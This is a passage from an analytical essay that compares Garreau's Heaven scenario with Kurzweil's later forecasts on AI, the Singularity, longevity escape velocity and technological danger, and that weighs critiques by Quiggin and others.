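Garreau's prologue raises the problem of unequal access without naming Kurzweil. In the law student's world, The Rest fall further and further behind. Lanier had described a harsher version in *One Half a Manifesto*, where the richest people become nearly immortal and may hardly belong to the same species as everyone else by the middle of the century. He linked this to the software dispute, guessing that immortality would be cheap if software improved a great deal, but that only the rich could afford it if software stayed as bad as it was.

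Kurzweil replies in *One Half of an Argument* that exponential growth soon makes such technologies almost free, and he points to the amount of good information on the web. The hundredfold fall in the price of speech recognition supports him. But if the technology keeps improving, getting it late matters even if everyone gets it eventually. If enhancements double in power every year and The Rest receive each version ten years after the rich, the rich will always have enhancements 1,024 times as powerful. If power doubles only every ten years, theirs will be twice as powerful, a gap that societies already live with in many other things. So the faster Kurzweil's curve is, the wider the gap that a delay of a few years creates. Much of medicine also consists of skilled people's time, which doesn't get cheaper the way chips do.

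Low prices don't help the Naturals, who could afford enhancement but refuse it. If anything, their position gets harder, because refusing looks more eccentric as the price falls. Garreau asked Lanier whether a Natural could connect with someone who had grown wings that display moving pictures. Lanier thought so, as long as both made an effort and the wings showed something better than reruns of *Gilligan's Island*. He worries less about enhanced people than about a society that becomes flavourless by imitating its computers.

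A more personal charge is that Heaven is selfish. In Thompson's summary of page 180, this techno-utopia is about the individual escaping disease and death, and "the individual" usually means "men in their 50s", the people who dream it up. Thompson attributes the charge to the Hell perspective in general rather than to any one critic. The description fits Kurzweil, who was 57, but it also fits Joy, Hell's own spokesman, who was 50. A selfish motive doesn't make a forecast false, and a cure for ageing would help women of 30 just as much. But the motive is a good reason to be suspicious of the dates, because a man of 57 has a strong interest in believing that the cure will arrive within about thirty years, as Kurzweil's three bridges require. Kurzweil comes closest to answering the charge in the 2001 reply, where he argues that nanotechnology and artificial intelligence could solve the old problems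 of poverty and suffering, which would benefit far more people than the inventors.

In his Scientific American review, Bostrom objected that Heaven's blessings arrive "without deliberate steering". He thinks people may enjoy indefinite lifespans if they develop the cure for ageing in time and avoid the disasters that Joy foresaw. Kurzweil agrees that technology amplifies destructive as well as creative powers, but his forecasts depend on competition, in which the better product wins. Competition improves whatever customers will pay for, and nobody in particular is paying to avoid a catastrophe.

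Thompson doubts that people would guide technology well even if they tried. He thinks human decisions tend to be self-centred, and he notes how many of Garreau's examples come from DARPA, which develops technology for defence. He is criticising Prevail and Garreau's later chapter on transcending human nature, which both rely on people making good choices. The criticism also applies to Heaven, because somebody has to pay for the research. In the prologue, Garreau describes a Pentagon programme meant to let soldiers sprint for fifteen minutes without taking a breath, which Kurzweil expected robotic blood cells to make possible.

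## How does the scenario compare with what Kurzweil wrote later?

Kurzweil published his own full account of the future, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a few months after Garreau's book, and followed it with *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Both books share the outline of the Heaven scenario, in which machines join the brain, people can copy minds, and lives have no fixed end. They differ from Garreau's portrait mainly in the dates and in the attention Kurzweil gives to danger.

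Kurzweil's dates for AI and the Singularity come from his own writing, but his two dates for longevity come from journalists' reports. In 2013, at 65, he expected that in 15 years medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year, according to The Week's *The forever man*. By July 2026, his date was around 2032, Gefen (2026) reported in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*.

| Source | Human-level AI | The Singularity | Longevity escape velocity | Joining mind and machine |
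|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garreau's book, 2005 | Greater than human before 2030 | Begins with that AI | – | Nanobots in the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | End of the 2020s | 2045 | – | Nanobots in the brain's capillaries |
| The Week, 2013 | – | – | About 2028 | Uploading by the 2040s |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 2029 | About 2045 | – | Brain linked to the cloud in the 2030s |
| Gefen, 2026 | – | – | About 2032 | – |

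### Why Garreau's Singularity comes earlier

In Garreau's summary, which Bostrom quoted in Scientific American, greater-than-human intelligence arrives before 2030 and begins the Singularity at once. Kurzweil puts about sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. He expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s (p. 25), meaning that a judge conversing with one by text couldn't tell it from a person. In a Q&A about the book, he calls this stage "just the precursor" and sets the Singularity at 2045.

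Garreau's timing is closer to Vernor Vinge's than to Kurzweil's. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, because the first machine cleverer than people would set off runaway change. Kurzweil set a much higher threshold for the Singularity, expecting the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

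Kurzweil's own figures don't quite produce a billion times the power of all human brains by 2045. He put the power of a brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020, and thought the amount doubled about every year. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 3.4 × 10²³ calculations per second by 2045. A billion times the power of 6.5 billion brains is 6.5 × 10³⁴ calculations per second, which would cost about $190 trillion, or four times what the world economy produced in 2005. Kurzweil therefore needs the doubling time to shrink, as he expected.

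The gap between Kurzweil's forecast and actual computing power has grown. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that the computing a dollar buys increased about 11,200-fold in the 18 years after 2005, doubling about every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have increased it 262,000-fold. Honigmann, who reviewed the book for The Spectator, puts the 2005 figure at around 12 million calculations per second per dollar. If that is right, $1,000 now buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, roughly a seventy-fifth of what Kurzweil forecast for 2020. That is enough to match a human brain only on the lowest estimates he mentions.

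Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He can say so partly because he now predicts a smaller event. In 2024 he expected people to extend their minds many millions of times over by 2045. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, a millionfold extension would cost about $8,000 a person, using the low estimate of the brain's power. The Singularity he described in 2005 would cost millions of trillions of dollars.

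Kurzweil's description of the connection also changed. In 2005 he wrote that billions of nanobots would spread through the brain's capillaries, as in Garreau's profile. In 2024 he wrote of linking the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that AI becomes an extension of people rather than a competitor.

Kurzweil's 2005 position on whether Heaven rebuilds humanity or replaces it was that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological" (p. 30), which answers the question mostly by definition. He also predicted that the superhuman intelligences will seem like devoted servants to the people Garreau calls Naturals, and that looking after these people will take only a trivial part of the machines' power. He gives little reason why the machines would keep wanting to look after them.

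### What the label Heaven leaves out

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil describes the coming era as "neither utopian nor dystopian" (p. 7) and warns that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations (p. 21). In his 2024 book, he writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question". Each book has a chapter on danger, which takes up about 7 per cent of its length.

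In 2005, Kurzweil thought the most urgent danger was an engineered virus, because the knowledge and tools for making one were far more widespread than those for an atomic bomb. He opposed giving up the technology, arguing that this would deprive people of its benefits and drive the work underground, leaving responsible scientists without access to the tools they needed for defence. He wanted a system that could sequence a new virus and quickly produce a drug to switch off its genes.

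The Covid pandemic later gave this idea a fair test. Scientists designed vaccines within weeks of reading the virus's genome, using a different technique from the one Kurzweil had in mind. His plan was sensible, but testing and approval, which don't happen on a computer, took most of a year.

His other defences are less convincing. Good nanobots would protect people from bad ones, and would have to copy themselves to keep up. Strong AI would protect people from nanobots. Against a hostile AI, he proposes "a yet more intelligent AI". His imaginary questioner compares this to the world resting on an endless stack of turtles, and Kurzweil replies that the more intelligent civilisation prevails. That would not protect people if the hostile civilisation were the more intelligent one. He refers readers to the book for a fuller strategy.

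On October 17, 2005, Kurzweil published an article in The New York Times with Bill Joy, whom Garreau had just presented as the spokesman for Hell. The US government had put the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy called this "extremely foolish". They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon that needed no rare material such as plutonium. They wrote that scientists could have published particular findings, such as the role of a key mutation, and shared the full sequence only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They also asked for international agreements to limit such publications and for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences.

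Supporters of publication said the data would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. No known attack has used the genome in the 21 years since, although that is also consistent with a small but real yearly risk. Kurzweil had already called for the data's removal eight days earlier, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005), so Joy didn't persuade him to take that position.

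The article makes Garreau's contrast between the two men look too sharp. Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Kurzweil's chapter on danger also has a section on "fine-grained relinquishment", so the two men disagreed about how much to give up.

Kurzweil later opposed a pause in AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he hadn't signed. He found the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague, and he thought those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also didn't want to delay benefits in medicine, education and energy, and believed more tailored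 measures could deal with the safety concerns.

His point about vagueness is reasonable. His point about coordination is weaker coming from him, because the agreements he had wanted on dangerous genomes face the same problem. If one country publishes a genome, the other countries' restraint no longer keeps it secret. He also worked at Google, which had a lot to lose from a pause.

### The moving date for escape velocity

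Suppose a man can expect to live ten more years. If medicine doesn't improve, a year later he can expect roughly nine. If medical advances during that year add three months to his life expectancy, he has nine and a quarter. If they add a full year, he still has ten, and he has reached longevity escape velocity.

This is much less than immortality. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032. Suppose a man of that age has a 9 per cent chance of dying each year, and medicine keeps his risk at that level. More than half of such men would still die within eight years. To live a thousand years on average, as Kurzweil told Garreau he planned to, a person needs a yearly risk of about 0.1 per cent, roughly that of a young adult. So doctors would have to make old people young again, not just stop them from getting older. According to Gefen, Kurzweil accepts that accidents, violence and infections would still kill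 people.

Kurzweil has moved his date twice. In the talk he gave at 53, around 2001, he expected medicine to pass the mark within ten years, or by about 2011. In 2013 he said about 2028, and in 2026 about 2032. The first revision moved the date by 17 years in 12, and at that rate the forecast would never come true. The second moved it by only four years in 13. If the date kept slipping at that slower rate, medicine would pass the mark in about 2035. But three forecasts are weak evidence of a trend, and his prediction also changed slightly, from life expectancy in 2013 to healthy life in 2026.

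The record of medicine is a better guide, and it is less favourable to Kurzweil. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s and let doctors overcome most major diseases, but heart disease and cancer are still the leading causes of death in rich countries. His 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 per cent. Yet life expectancy in the United States rose by only about a year between 2005 and 2023, or less than three weeks per year. Covid and drug overdoses held the figure down, but even without them the gain would have been nowhere near a year per year.

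Kurzweil can be wrong and still come closer than his critics, as he probably did with weight-loss drugs. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that scientists had already done this in mice, and in the book he predicted that drugs for humans would arrive in five to ten years (p. 12). Powerful weight-loss drugs did reach the market, but the best known, semaglutide, won US approval for obesity only in 2021, at least six years later than he forecast. It also works differently from the drug he predicted, mainly by making people want to eat less.

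According to Gefen, Kurzweil now expects progress to come mainly from AI, which he thinks will search millions of possible molecules, simulate biological processes and suggest treatments much faster than laboratories can. Researchers are already testing drugs aimed at the mechanisms of ageing and "partial reprogramming", which tries to return damaged cells to a younger state. But Gefen describes scientists as far from convinced. Most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early trials in people, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age rather than ageing as a whole.

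The date of 2032 seems unlikely because a treatment now in early trials would have to finish them, win approval and reach patients within six years. Researchers would also have to show that it keeps people alive longer, which they can only do by waiting to see how long people live. AI could greatly shorten the search for treatments without shortening that wait.

### The AI forecast and John Quiggin's dissent

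The date for AI has held up far better. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a bet on a version with unusually strict rules. He points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has also made the stronger claim that machines will match every human ability by 2029.

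Machines have already exceeded most people's expectations in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Wilson (2026) reported a similar shift in forecasting in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots were statistically tied on questions from May to August, whereas the humans had led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025.

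Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, shows how far opinion has moved. In *The Singularity Is Far* he wrote that he shared Kurzweil's ethical sense but not his technological optimism. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, after a run of AI results in his field, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would settle the field's most famous open problem, which is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

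Kurzweil's Turing test forecast therefore looks likely to come true on time. The stronger claim is still open, since METR found that models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and much of what people do is physical. The computing power that $1,000 buys fell well short of his forecast, and companies made up the difference by spending billions of dollars on their largest machines.

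The economist John Quiggin disagrees. On October 19, 2026, he compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always said to be 20 years away (*The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin, 2026). Most of the piece is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, and he thinks the review already contained the analysis that economists need now.

The comparison with fusion is the weakest part of Quiggin's 2005 review. The predicted date for fusion keeps moving, but Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI at 2029 for 27 years, and machines have come much closer to that level. A review from 2005 also isn't evidence of what machines can do in 2026. Quiggin's headline would be a fair description of longevity escape velocity.

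Quiggin's observations about the rest of the economy have held up better. He argued that technology outside computing had slowed drastically, and that recent biotechnology had produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. He could download shelves of other books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. He was also unimpressed by Kurzweil's supplements. Kurzweil put his own biological age at about 40, but Quiggin thought the photograph on the dust jacket showed a man in his early fifties.

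Quiggin's main economic argument is that the effect of cheaper computing on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price. If the elasticity is greater than one, spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is less than one, the share shrinks. He also made this argument in Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005).

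A small difference in the price elasticity of demand for computing can greatly change how much computing adds to economic growth. Suppose that computing starts as 5 per cent of the economy, its price halves ten times, and spending on everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, each halving raises spending on computing by 41 per cent, and its share ends at about 63 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving cuts spending by 29 per cent, and the share ends at about 0.16 per cent. If productivity in computing then grows by 70 per cent a year, a rate Quiggin gives for digital communications after 1990, computing adds about 44 percentage points a year to growth with the higher elasticity and about a tenth of a point with the lower one.

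This is a serious objection to Heaven, even if AI succeeds. Machines could prove theorems at a superhuman rate while the cost of housing, nursing and clinical trials hardly changed, and these would then take up most of people's spending. But the elasticity can change. A computer that can only calculate has limited uses, whereas one that can do most office work competes for jobs that earn a large share of all wages, so demand for it should be much more elastic. If AI also learns to run laboratories and build houses, Quiggin's slow sectors will start to behave like his fast one. His argument gives good reason to doubt that machine intelligence will quickly bring abundance, but much less reason to doubt that such intelligence will arrive.

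### Has Heaven's early warning sign appeared?

One of Garreau's early signs of Heaven, which Bostrom picked out in his review, is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. This has probably happened, at least among people who follow technology. In 2015 Garreau wrote that "Singularitarian utopianism" had been the dominant prediction in Silicon Valley for almost a decade.

The term has also lost some of its meaning over time. *What is the Singularity?* describes how Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches executives about new technology, uses the word for any rapid disruption, such as digital photography replacing film. Used that way, the word doesn't refer to Garreau's Heaven scenario.

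Even in its full sense, the phrase is poor evidence, because popular books and films could spread it whether or not Heaven were coming, and it would be just as common on the way to Hell. Suppose someone gives Heaven a 10 per cent chance, and thinks the phrase would have a 95 per cent chance of catching on if Heaven were coming and an 80 per cent chance if it weren't. Hearing it everywhere should raise their estimate to just under 12 per cent. Quiggin's headline about the Singularity being postponed counts towards the sign as much as the titles of Kurzweil's books do.
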